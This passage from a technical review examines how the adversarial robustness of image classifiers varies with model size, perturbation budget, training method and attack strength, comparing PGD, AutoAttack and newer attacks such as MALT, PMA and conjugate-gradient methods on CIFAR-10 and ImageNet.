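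None of these studies reports AutoAttack accuracy at several budgets for models of several sizes trained identically. The curves from Liu and colleagues come closest, but the paper gives no numbers above 4/255. For networks with several hundred million parameters or more, the available evidence is the captioning tests of AdvXL's encoders. The larger networks do better in these tests, but the tests do not isolate the effect of size.

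The comparisons nevertheless roughly agree that when the perturbation budget doubles, a network with about four times as many parameters keeps the same share of its accuracy as the smaller network, or up to 5 or 6 percentage points more. Its absolute accuracy at the larger budget is usually higher too, which contradicts the stronger claim that size makes networks worse there.

### What training at a larger budget costs

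Another option is to train at the larger budget instead of relying on the accuracy a model keeps above its training budget. Addepalli and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using four training methods. Each cell below gives the result of training at 8/255, then at 16/255. GAMA-PGD is a 100-step gradient attack, and "friendly" adversarial training stops each training attack once it has fooled the network a set number of times.

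| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 81.1% → 64.9% | 48.6% → 46.2% | 15.8% → 26.7% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.4% → 75.3% | 48.1% → 47.3% | 15.2% → 22.9% |
| AWP | 80.5% → 71.6% | 49.9% → 40.6% | 19.7% → 15.9% |
| TRADES | 80.5% → 75.3% | 49.4% → 35.1% | 19.3% → 10.1% |

Plain PGD training gained 11 points at 16/255 and lost 16 on clean images. TRADES and AWP lost accuracy everywhere, even at the budget they were trained for. The training budget also affects how quickly accuracy declines far more than model size does. Under GAMA-PGD, the ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255 kept 32% of its 8/255 accuracy at 16/255, while the one trained at 16/255 kept 57%. Going from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-34-10 raised the corresponding share by 2 or 3 points.

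One reason for this drawback is that the training labels can conflict with the perturbed images. At 16/255, an attack can make a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, yet standard adversarial training still penalises the network unless it outputs "frog". Another reason is that optimisation can stall. According to Addepalli and colleagues, Shaeiri and colleagues found that the loss stops improving very early when a network trains on large perturbations from the start. To address this, Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 8/255 and then fine-tuned at 16/255 for five epochs, much as Singh and colleagues later did on ImageNet.

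Addepalli and colleagues' own method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), tackles both problems. The "oracle" is a person who labels the perturbed image. With a final budget of 16/255, the training goes as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, the attacks stay within 4/255. The budget then rises in a straight line and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give the same answer on clean and perturbed images, as in TRADES.
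3. Above 12/255, every second batch uses attacks that have to keep the image similar to the original, measured by the LPIPS perceptual distance. The network must still match its answer on the clean image.
4. The remaining batches use ordinary attacks, which may change what the picture shows. Here the target is a mixture of the network's answer on the clean image and its answer on a strongly perturbed copy. The weight on the clean answer falls from 1 to 0.8.

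Their ablation on a ResNet-18, again with GAMA-PGD, separates the effect of the rising budget from that of the changed targets:

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Rising budget | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising budget, steps 3 and 4 included (OA-AT) | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

The gradual increase recovers 5.6 points of clean accuracy but lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 1 point. The changed targets recover another 3 points of clean accuracy and lower accuracy at 16/255 by a further 2.2. At 16/255, OA-AT is less robust than the fixed-budget network but more robust than AWP trained at 8/255, which has the same clean accuracy as OA-AT and 19.7% accuracy under this attack.

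A small increase in the training budget does less harm. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10s at 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 and tested them at 8/255. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% and 51.8%. With extra unlabelled images, the gain was at most 0.4 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. TRADES with the same images became slightly less robust.

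On ImageNet, a budget of 16/255 caused a failure that was absent at 8/255. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that a ResNet-152 trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images had 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, compared with 39.2% when trained on perturbed images alone. They traced the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using averages over a whole batch. Clean images and images perturbed by 16/255 produce different averages, so a single set does not suit both. Keeping separate averages for each restored accuracy to 38.3%.

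Large budgets can also require a stronger and slower training attack. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to 5, the network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images with ordinary batch normalisation lost all its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, while the one trained on perturbed images alone lost 3.3 points.

### Whether extra capacity lowers the cost

If larger training budgets reduce clean accuracy because networks lack capacity, larger networks should lose less of it. Results for the ImageNet models in Singh and colleagues' comparison are mixed. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points for XCiT-S and 4.6 for XCiT-L, but by about 4 points for both ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B. The ConvNeXts had the advantage of starting from networks already robust at 4/255, which may have helped the smaller one most.

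When models are trained and evaluated at the same budget, larger models have about the same relative advantage in robust accuracy at 4/255 as at 8/255. XCiT-L's robust accuracy is 14% higher than XCiT-S's in relative terms at 4/255 and 15% higher at 8/255. ConvNeXt-B's is 14% higher than ConvNeXt-T's at 4/255 and 12% higher at 8/255. Extra capacity does not seem to help more at larger budgets, at least between 4/255 and 8/255 and for networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

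On CIFAR, the benefit of OA-AT shows no clear trend with model size. Under AutoAttack at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it beat AWP by 2.8 points with a ResNet-18, 2.3 with a ResNet-34 and 3.5 with a WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.6 points with the ResNet-18 and 1.4 with the WRN-34-10. With OA-AT, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 had nearly the same accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, about 22%, although ResNet-34 led by 2.3 points at 8/255.

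Another result suggests that capacity does little to resolve the conflict in the labels. Removing the requirement that some attacks keep the image similar to the original lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points for the ResNet-18 and 1.9 points for the WRN-34-10, which has four times as many parameters. If the training targets are the problem, the two drops should be similar, because a larger network can fit a misleading label just as well as a correct one.

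The best evidence that capacity helps comes from Xie and Yuille, who trained ResNets of up to 638 layers on ImageNet at a larger budget of 16/255. Going from 152 to 338 layers improved accuracy under their 2,000-step PGD attack by 2.4 points, while the same increase in depth improved the clean accuracy of normally trained networks by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, whereas normal training gained little from depth beyond about 200. Deeper networks also lost less clean accuracy to adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-638 reached 68.7% on clean images, 6.1 points more than the adversarially trained ResNet-152. A normally trained ResNet-152 reaches 78.9%, so the extra layers recovered over a third of the clean accuracy that ResNet-152 lost to adversarial training.

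Xie and Yuille's attack had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000. This is much harder than causing any mistake, so their accuracies at 16/255 would be far lower under AutoAttack. They also trained the networks at the same budget as the attack. Their results therefore show that deeper networks can learn to resist large perturbations better, but they don't show that depth helps a network trained on small perturbations resist larger ones.

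## Does the gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrink as models grow?

Even at the training budget, a network can look more robust than it is if the attack misses adversarial examples. Researchers who train many networks often test them with PGD because it takes much less computing time than AutoAttack, so an apparent benefit of size could partly reflect a weak test. The three views of scale make different predictions about the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. If larger networks are smoother, PGD should find most of the misclassified points by following the gradients, and the gap should shrink. If larger networks fit the attack used in training, which is usually PGD on cross-entropy, the gap should grow. The sceptical view predicts no particular change.

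### An early warning from Inception v3

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) raised the same question before AutoAttack existed, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet network, on batches that were half clean and half perturbed. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by factors from 0.5 to 2, so the widest network had roughly 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. The training attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, using a budget drawn at random for each image, up to 16/255.

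They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Under one-step attacks, this ratio rose steadily with width and came close to 1 at twice the normal width. Under iterative attacks, it usually rose with width too, but it didn't come close to 1 for any network.

Accuracy also differed greatly between one-step and iterative attacks. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network of normal width had 74.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 7.5% under an iterative version of the same attack. Under another iterative attack, which simply raised the loss, it had 25.2%, slightly less than the 28.1% of a network with no adversarial training. Someone who saw only the one-step results might have concluded that a wide enough network nearly solved the problem.

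Kurakin and colleagues also found a clear case of a network fitting the attack it was trained on. When they trained and tested with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, accuracy was 87.6% on adversarial images at 4/255 and 76.6% on clean images. That method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. This effect, which they called label leaking, disappeared under iterative attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable.

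### Where PGD falls short

PGD can stop too early, as the drop in accuracy from PGD-7 to PGD-20 on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues showed. But extra steps soon make little difference. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) attacked a network trained with the same method. Going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but the next 80 steps lowered it by only 0.4. If AutoAttack lowers accuracy by several points more than 100-step PGD does, the number of steps is probably not the reason.

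The loss function can also steer the attack in the wrong direction. Cross-entropy gradients tend to be smallest on the images that PGD still has to make the network misclassify, because the network classifies them correctly and often confidently. For an adversarially trained network, Wang and Zhang measured an average squared gradient length of 0.4 on correctly classified images and 28.9 on misclassified ones. The smallest value was about 10⁻²⁶. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients are a problem only if rounding errors change those signs.

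Wang and Zhang thought small gradients might make a network robust and designed a training method to produce them. Their network had 63.7% accuracy under PGD-100 on cross-entropy, compared with 47.2% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. It is hard to tell from this result alone whether the gradients are small because small changes to the image don't affect the network's answer, or because extreme confidence hides the changes that do. Wang and Zhang therefore also ran attacks on a margin loss.

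Even with a precise gradient, an attack can fail because it targets the wrong rival class. Suppose the correct class leads rival A by 2 logits and rival B by 3. Within the budget, an attacker can reduce A's deficit by 1.6 or B's by 4, but not both. An attack aimed at A falls 0.4 short, while one aimed at B succeeds. An untargeted margin loss uses only the closest rival, so the attack targets A and fails. Cross-entropy also favours A because its gradient weights each rival by its probability. A's weight starts at e¹, or about 2.7, times B's and grows to e²·⁶, or about 13, times B's by the time A is only 0.4 behind. AutoAttack reduces this problem by targeting up to nine incorrect classes in turn.

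Gradient masking is more serious, because the network's design or training makes its gradients a poor guide everywhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes one example, a defence that replaces a network's last layer with a module that compares each image's features with an average for each class. The module computes some of these averages from the network's own predictions for the current batch. Predicted labels are discrete and so have no useful gradient, so the module substitutes a smooth approximation. This approximation can be inaccurate, and the averages jump whenever an attack step changes a prediction.

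In early experiments, Wang used only the averages from the current batch. The module appeared to make the network more robust, but this gain disappeared when Wang attacked the ordinary last layer underneath. The final version also uses averages from the whole dataset, which are more stable. Wang tests it with Auto-PGD on two substitute models and with Square Attack.

Standard ViTs and wide ResNets have no such module, so their gaps between PGD and AutoAttack more likely come from the loss function and the choice of target class, unless something went wrong in training.

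### A gap that accounts for accuracy

Raw gaps are hard to compare when networks differ in accuracy. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a ConViT-S, a small transformer with some of the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial training, its accuracy was 34.6% under PGD-20 and 30.6% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.0 points. With an improved recipe, its accuracy was 53.1% and 48.9%, a gap of 4.3 points. The second gap is slightly larger, but that network also classified many more images correctly under PGD-20, which left more for AutoAttack to defeat.

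The normalised gap takes this into account:

$$g = \frac{R_{\text{PGD}} - R_{\text{AA}}}{R_{\text{PGD}}}$$

Here R_PGD and R_AA are the robust accuracies under the two attacks. If AutoAttack defeats every image that PGD defeats, which is nearly true in practice, then among the images that withstand PGD, g is the share that AutoAttack defeats. It is 11.6% for the first ConViT-S and 8.0% for the second. The quantity 1 − g is the equivalent of retention for a stronger attack at the same budget.

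If accuracy rises with model size while the raw gap stays constant, the normalised gap falls. A claim that the gap shrinks is therefore most convincing when both measures fall.

### Four families of transformers on CIFAR-10

Mo and colleagues compare model sizes directly. They took transformers pre-trained normally on ImageNet and trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, using 10-step PGD at 8/255. DeiT is a ViT with a different pre-training recipe, and Swin processes the image in several stages of decreasing resolution.

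The improved recipe weakens the training attack at first. When computing the attack, it randomly blocks gradients that pass through the attention layers and removes the perturbation from random patches of the image. Both effects start at full strength and fade to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs.

The next table gives the results with this recipe. The raw gap and the first normalised gap compare AutoAttack with PGD-20 on cross-entropy, and the last column compares AutoAttack with 20-step PGD on a margin loss.

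| Network | PGD-20, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Gap (points) | Normalised gap, cross-entropy | Normalised gap, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 51.73% | 47.33% | 4.40 | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| ViT-B | 53.80% | 50.03% | 3.77 | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| DeiT-Ti | 50.33% | 45.99% | 4.34 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| DeiT-S | 52.52% | 48.34% | 4.18 | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| ConViT-Ti | 49.86% | 45.42% | 4.44 | 8.9% | 4.3% |
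| ConViT-S | 53.10% | 48.85% | 4.25 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| ConViT-B | 53.36% | 49.33% | 4.03 | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Swin-Ti | 48.87% | 45.31% | 3.56 | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Swin-S | 50.02% | 46.17% | 3.85 | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Swin-B | 51.47% | 47.50% | 3.97 | 7.7% | 4.6% |

Both measures of the gap between cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack shrink with model size for ViT, DeiT and ConViT, and grow slightly for Swin. The normalised gap has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points for each network. The declines for ViT and for ConViT from Ti to B are therefore probably real differences between those particular networks, while the changes for DeiT and Swin could be due to chance. Mo and colleagues report no error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

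The training recipe can also reverse the trend. With standard adversarial training, Swin's normalised gap falls from 8.3% for Ti to 7.5% for S and 6.6% for B. ConViT's gap stays at about 12% at all three sizes, although those networks trained badly and had at most 62% accuracy on clean images.

ViT-B's lead over ViT-S grows from 2.1 points under PGD-20 to 2.7 under AutoAttack, and ConViT-B's lead over ConViT-Ti grows from 3.5 to 3.9. Only Swin-B's lead over Swin-Ti falls, from 2.6 points to 2.2. These results count against the idea that larger networks fit their training attack more closely. That attack was PGD on cross-entropy, so if the idea were right, much of the larger networks' lead should disappear under AutoAttack.

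But when PGD uses the margin loss, the gap shrinks almost not at all with size, as the last column of the table shows. The normalised gap stays between 4% and 5% for nearly every network, and it rises from ViT-S to ViT-B. The narrowing against cross-entropy PGD therefore seems to come from the loss function. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowers measured accuracy by 2.6 points for ViT-S but only 1.5 for ViT-B. Going from 20 to 100 steps with cross-entropy changes accuracy by less than 0.4 points for every network in the table.

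The gradient formula suggests a possible reason. If a single rival r holds all the probability that the correct class y does not, the cross-entropy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y)$$

If all the probability outside the true class falls on one rival class, the cross-entropy gradient has the same direction as the margin loss gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same step with either loss. If the probability is spread over several rivals, the directions differ. Larger networks may spread this probability over fewer classes, which would make cross-entropy a more effective loss for the attack. Testing this would require the networks' output probabilities, which Mo and colleagues do not report.

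The dataset affects the gap more than size does. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. With the improved recipe, the average gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack was 1.0 point, compared with 4.1 on CIFAR-10. The gap showed no consistent trend with size. It fell from 2.2 points to 0.4 between ViT-S and ViT-B but rose from 0.6 to 2.4 between ConViT-Ti and ConViT-B. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so a gap of 1 point would be only five images.

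### Two networks of the same size on ImageNet

On ImageNet itself, Mo and colleagues tested only ViT-B and Swin-B, both with just under 90 million parameters. They trained each for 10 epochs against 5-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Because the models are so close in size, differences in their gaps between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy reflect architecture and training rather than size.

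| Network | Recipe | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss | AutoAttack | Normalised gap, cross-entropy | Normalised gap, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Standard | 33.18% | 32.02% | 28.81% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B | Improved | 37.96% | 38.92% | 34.62% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Swin-B | Standard | 40.72% | 42.31% | 37.91% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Swin-B | Improved | 41.37% | 43.16% | 38.61% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

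The improved recipe cuts ViT-B's normalised gap between cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack by a third, from 13.2% to 8.8%, and its raw gap from 4.4 points to 3.3. This change is larger than any between model sizes in the CIFAR-10 table, though the number of parameters stays the same. Replacing ViT-B with Swin-B under the standard recipe makes an even bigger difference.

Again, the apparent improvement depends on the attack's loss. With the margin loss, all four normalised gaps are between 10% and 11%, and ViT-B's rises slightly with the improved recipe. The margin-loss attack is also weaker than the cross-entropy one on three of the four networks, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so the highest-scoring wrong class at the start is less likely to be the easiest target. This may weaken the margin-loss attack, which targets one wrong class at a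 time, more than the cross-entropy attack, which gives some weight to all of them.

A single PGD attack can therefore make the gap look narrower or wider for reasons mostly unrelated to the network's robustness. Comparisons across model sizes are more reliable if they use both losses.

### The effect of training method

The training method affects the gap even when the architecture stays the same. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compare 24 methods for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They took 21 results from a published benchmark and trained the other three networks with the benchmark's code. All used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and each result is an average over three runs. Most of the methods use a single attack step in training to reduce computation.

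The table gives a selection. PGD-50 uses a step size of 2/255.

| Training recipe | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 | 4.3% |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 | 6.8% |
| NuAT (single-step) | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 | 8.3% |
| Adaptive ℓp step (single-step) | 51.97% | 46.77% | 5.20 | 10.0% |
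| Plain single-step | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.21 | 12.3% |
| SSAT (single-step) | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 | 25.5% |

The two multi-step recipes have the smallest normalised gaps of all 24. The others range from 8.3% to 12.5%, apart from SSAT and another recipe, ELLE, whose results varied greatly between runs. SSAT scores about as well as the adaptive ℓp method under PGD-50, but more than 8 points lower under AutoAttack.

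However, a narrow gap does not make a network robust. Weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training, nearly doubles the gap of multi-step PGD training in points but also raises AutoAttack accuracy by 6.2 points. Larger networks could likewise be more accurate under AutoAttack even if their gaps were wider.

Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network stays accurate against the one-step attack it trained on but loses nearly all its accuracy against attacks with more steps. Mehouachi and Jabari report this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After plain single-step training at 6/255, it classified 48.6% of clean images correctly, but only 0.08% under PGD-50.

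Their adaptive method is meant to prevent such failures. When the gradient is concentrated in a few colour values, it shifts the training step from the ℓ∞ norm towards the ℓ2 norm, so the step follows the gradient more closely. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, they report 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The gap is 8.9 points, or 17.3% of the PGD accuracy, compared with 10.0% of the PGD accuracy for the same method on the much smaller ResNet-18.

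The two WRN-28-10 figures don't establish that the larger network has the wider gap, because they seem to come from different training runs. The clean accuracies in the two tables differ (81.67% and 79.81%), and another method in the same tables has 0% accuracy under PGD-50 but 35.77% under AutoAttack, which is practically impossible for a single network. The ResNet-18 results are more trustworthy because the benchmark runs every attack on the same saved network.

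The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 trained with multi-step PGD and weight averaging had 31.90% accuracy under PGD-50 and 26.90% under AutoAttack. Its normalised gap was 15.7%, more than twice that of the same recipe on CIFAR-10. With 99 wrong classes instead of nine, PGD has more chances to push an image towards a class where the attack fails when another would have worked, but CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways.

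### The one-point gap in the scaling-law study

Bartoldson and colleagues report a typical gap of about 1 point for their margin-loss PGD-40. For a network with 71% accuracy under that attack, this is a normalised gap of 1.4%, much lower than the 4% to 5% for the margin-loss attack on the transformers. The size of the networks or the huge synthetic datasets might explain the difference, but this comparison does not establish that.

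The training loss is a more likely explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES. Mo and colleagues also used it on their smallest transformers, and those networks already have a small gap under a margin-loss attack:

| Network | Training loss | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, margin loss | AutoAttack | Gap, margin loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | TRADES | 49.63% | 46.78% | 46.25% | 0.53 |
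| DeiT-Ti | MART | 49.52% | 45.95% | 44.34% | 1.61 |
| Swin-Ti | TRADES | 49.30% | 46.45% | 45.74% | 0.71 |
| Swin-Ti | MART | 49.82% | 46.10% | 44.54% | 1.56 |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. With TRADES, even these tiny networks have a gap of less than 1 point between margin-loss PGD and AutoAttack, so a gap that small does not require a large network. The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. Under cross-entropy PGD, the Swin-Ti trained with MART scores slightly higher than the one trained with TRADES, but under AutoAttack it scores 1.2 points lower.

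The gap could still grow or shrink across the eight sizes, since 1 point is only a single typical figure. If it changed by half a point between the smallest and largest wide ResNets, the scaling law's estimate of the benefit of size under AutoAttack would be off by half a point. That is small compared with the gain of about 7 points that the law predicts between those two sizes.

### Why AdvXL cannot settle the question

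The largest adversarially trained classifiers would test this best, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* runs PGD and AutoAttack on different networks. Its scaling study reports accuracy only under PGD-20 with a step size of 1/255, and its comparison with earlier work reports accuracy only under AutoAttack.

The ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B has 68.2% accuracy under PGD-20 and 69.8% under AutoAttack. The gap is negative, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack, because the network tested with AutoAttack had also been through the last training stage at 336 × 336 pixels. The AutoAttack test also used only a subset of the validation images.

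These figures alone are not enough to separate the gap from the effect of the extra training. If AutoAttack would have defeated 7% of the images that the network still classified correctly under PGD before the last stage, the network's AutoAttack accuracy was about 63.4% at that point, and the last stage added more than 6 points. If the gap was zero, the last stage added only 1.6 points. The ViT-g has no PGD-20 result, so we can't tell from the two largest networks whether the gap changes as size increases from at least 300 million parameters to a billion.

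The missing AutoAttack results could also change the ranking of the smaller AdvXL models. When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT-L had 55.0% accuracy under PGD-20 and the ViT-H had 54.8%. If the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy were 0.3 points larger for the ViT-L than for the ViT-H, the ViT-H would be more accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the gaps for ViT-S and ViT-B differed by twice that much.

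In paired results for transformers of up to about 90 million parameters, larger networks often have a slightly smaller gap when PGD uses cross-entropy, by up to 2 percentage points of the images that survive PGD. This pattern does not appear when PGD uses a margin loss. The gains from size in these experiments also hold under AutoAttack, and PGD does not systematically exaggerate them. Changing the training recipe can move the gap by 4 points or more at a fixed size, so a PGD result for a large network trained in a new way is a poor substitute for an AutoAttack result.

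## Do the largest models hold up against attacks stronger than AutoAttack?

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If newer attacks lowered the measured accuracy of large networks much more than that of small ones, the benefit of size would be smaller than it appears on leaderboards. Several newer attacks find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, and their developers tested them on robust networks of different sizes.

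### How the newer attacks search

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim only at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, out of 999 on ImageNet. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the candidates differently. For correct class y and candidate class j, they compute

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|}$$

The numerator is the gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes as the image changes. Suppose class A trails by 2 logits and closes 0.5 per unit of perturbation, while class B trails by 3 and closes 1.5. A needs 4 units and B only 2, so B is the better target despite its lower logit. The score is exact for a linear classifier under ℓ2, and robust networks seem close enough to linear near an image for the ranking to help. MALT scores the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits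 and runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the best scores. On two ImageNet images that had withstood AutoAttack, it succeeded with classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

Another approach is to choose better starting points. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, found that it helps to start by lowering the correct class's logit on some networks and, surprisingly, by raising it on others. Their attack records which initial directions worked in a first run and favours similar ones in later runs. It also stops attacking images whose loss stays low and uses the saved steps on the rest. On nearly 50 defences, it reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the iterations.

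The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changes the loss. It maximises the probability of the strongest rival r minus that of the correct class y. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x (p_r - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} + p_r\,\nabla_x \log p_r$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy term, which moves the input away from the correct class. The second moves it towards one other class, and gains weight as that class's score approaches the correct class's. With Auto-PGD, this loss lowered accuracy on ImageNet networks by an average of 1.2 points more than the best of three older losses, but by only 0.2 points more on CIFAR-10. The larger effect on ImageNet makes sense, because an attack that considers only the logits of the top few classes ignores far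 more classes there.

The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) changes the direction of each step. Instead of the current gradient g, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, follow the sign of

$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k\, s_{k-1}$$

where β depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. The search moves further at each step and commits less to one rival. On CIFAR-10, the strongest wrong class changed during the attack for 42% of images, compared with 1.4% under Auto-PGD. Of the images that only ACG defeated, 96% ended up in a different class from the one Auto-PGD was pursuing. A later version, ReACG, comes from Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. It reduces β when the old direction would swamp the new gradient, and it keeps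 the step size large for longer.

### How much further accuracy falls

Xie and colleagues combine PMA with targeted Auto-PGD into an attack called PMA+, which runs in a quarter of AutoAttack's time. The next table shows how many more points of accuracy PMA+ and MALT remove than AutoAttack does. The networks in each family come from the same team.

| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack accuracy, Xie and colleagues | Extra drop, PMA+ | Extra drop, MALT |
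|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 0.11 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 70.70% | 0.09 | – |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 47.60% | 0.04 | – |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 49.65% | 0.07 | – |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 53.84% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 55.86% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 54.30% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 57.26% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

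The extra drops in accuracy are tiny and show no trend with model size. MALT fools each model on one to three more images out of 5,000 than AutoAttack does. The WRN-70-16 leads the WRN-28-10 by 3.39 points under AutoAttack and 3.41 under PMA+, and the ConvNeXt-L leads the ConvNeXt-T by 8.26 points under AutoAttack and 8.25 under PMA+.

A much larger ensemble of attacks lowers accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack does. Xie and colleagues ran PMA and then 16 other attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. On the nine that are plain adversarially trained networks, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. The last eight attacks together lowered it by at most 0.05 points on any of the nine. This suggests that attacks of this kind have found nearly all the adversarial examples they can. But all 17 attacks rely on gradients, so they could all miss the same examples.

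The conjugate-gradient results look bigger because they are measured against Auto-PGD alone, not the full AutoAttack. With a margin loss, ReACG lowers accuracy by 1.0 point more than Auto-PGD does for ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, 0.8 for S, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for L. With the DLR loss, the differences are 1.5, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points. If anything, the larger networks lose slightly less. However, ReACG alone is weaker than the full AutoAttack, leaving ConvNeXt-L at 58.5% accuracy, about 0.8 points above its AutoAttack score.

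In one ImageNet family, the larger networks lose more points of robust accuracy when ACG replaces Auto-PGD with five restarts, but not a larger share of the images that withstood Auto-PGD. The drop is 0.72 points for a ResNet-18, 0.84 for a ResNet-50 and 0.96 for a double-width ResNet-50. Because more images withstood Auto-PGD on the larger networks, these drops amount to 2.7%, 2.3% and 2.3% of those images.

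None of these studies includes a network with a billion parameters. The largest plain network is a WRN-106-16, which has roughly 415 million parameters, assuming that parameter count keeps growing with depth at the same rate for wide ResNets of that width. Its accuracy was 0.08 points lower under PMA+ than under AutoAttack. The largest ImageNet networks are ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, with just under 200 million parameters each. None of the studies tested AdvXL's ViT-H or ViT-g with these attacks, so those models' scores are based on AutoAttack.

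### Small errors beside larger ones

The newer attacks lower the robust accuracy of plain networks by at most 0.2 points, far less than the 2 to 8 points that separate model sizes. Even AdvXL's ViT-g would keep its 1.2-point lead over its ViT-H, provided the billion-parameter network responds to these attacks as the smaller ones do.

The choice of test images affects the scores more than the new attacks do. For the five ImageNet networks that both teams tested, Xie and colleagues report AutoAttack scores 2.1 to 2.7 points lower than Melamed and colleagues do, probably because the teams used different images. ConvNeXt-L leads ConvNeXt-B, both with a ConvStem, by 2.0 points in one study and 1.4 in the other. Neither new attack changes that lead by more than 0.02 points.

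Xie and colleagues also tested robust ImageNet networks on captioned web photographs. These have no ImageNet labels, so an image counted as robust if the attack did not change the network's original prediction. On a sample of 10,000 images, AutoAttack left 16.5% of predictions unchanged for Swin-B and 16.3% for Swin-L, whereas Swin-L leads by 3 points on ImageNet. Many of the photographs probably fit no ImageNet class well, which would make the original predictions easy to change, but the result suggests that the benefit of size may depend on the images.

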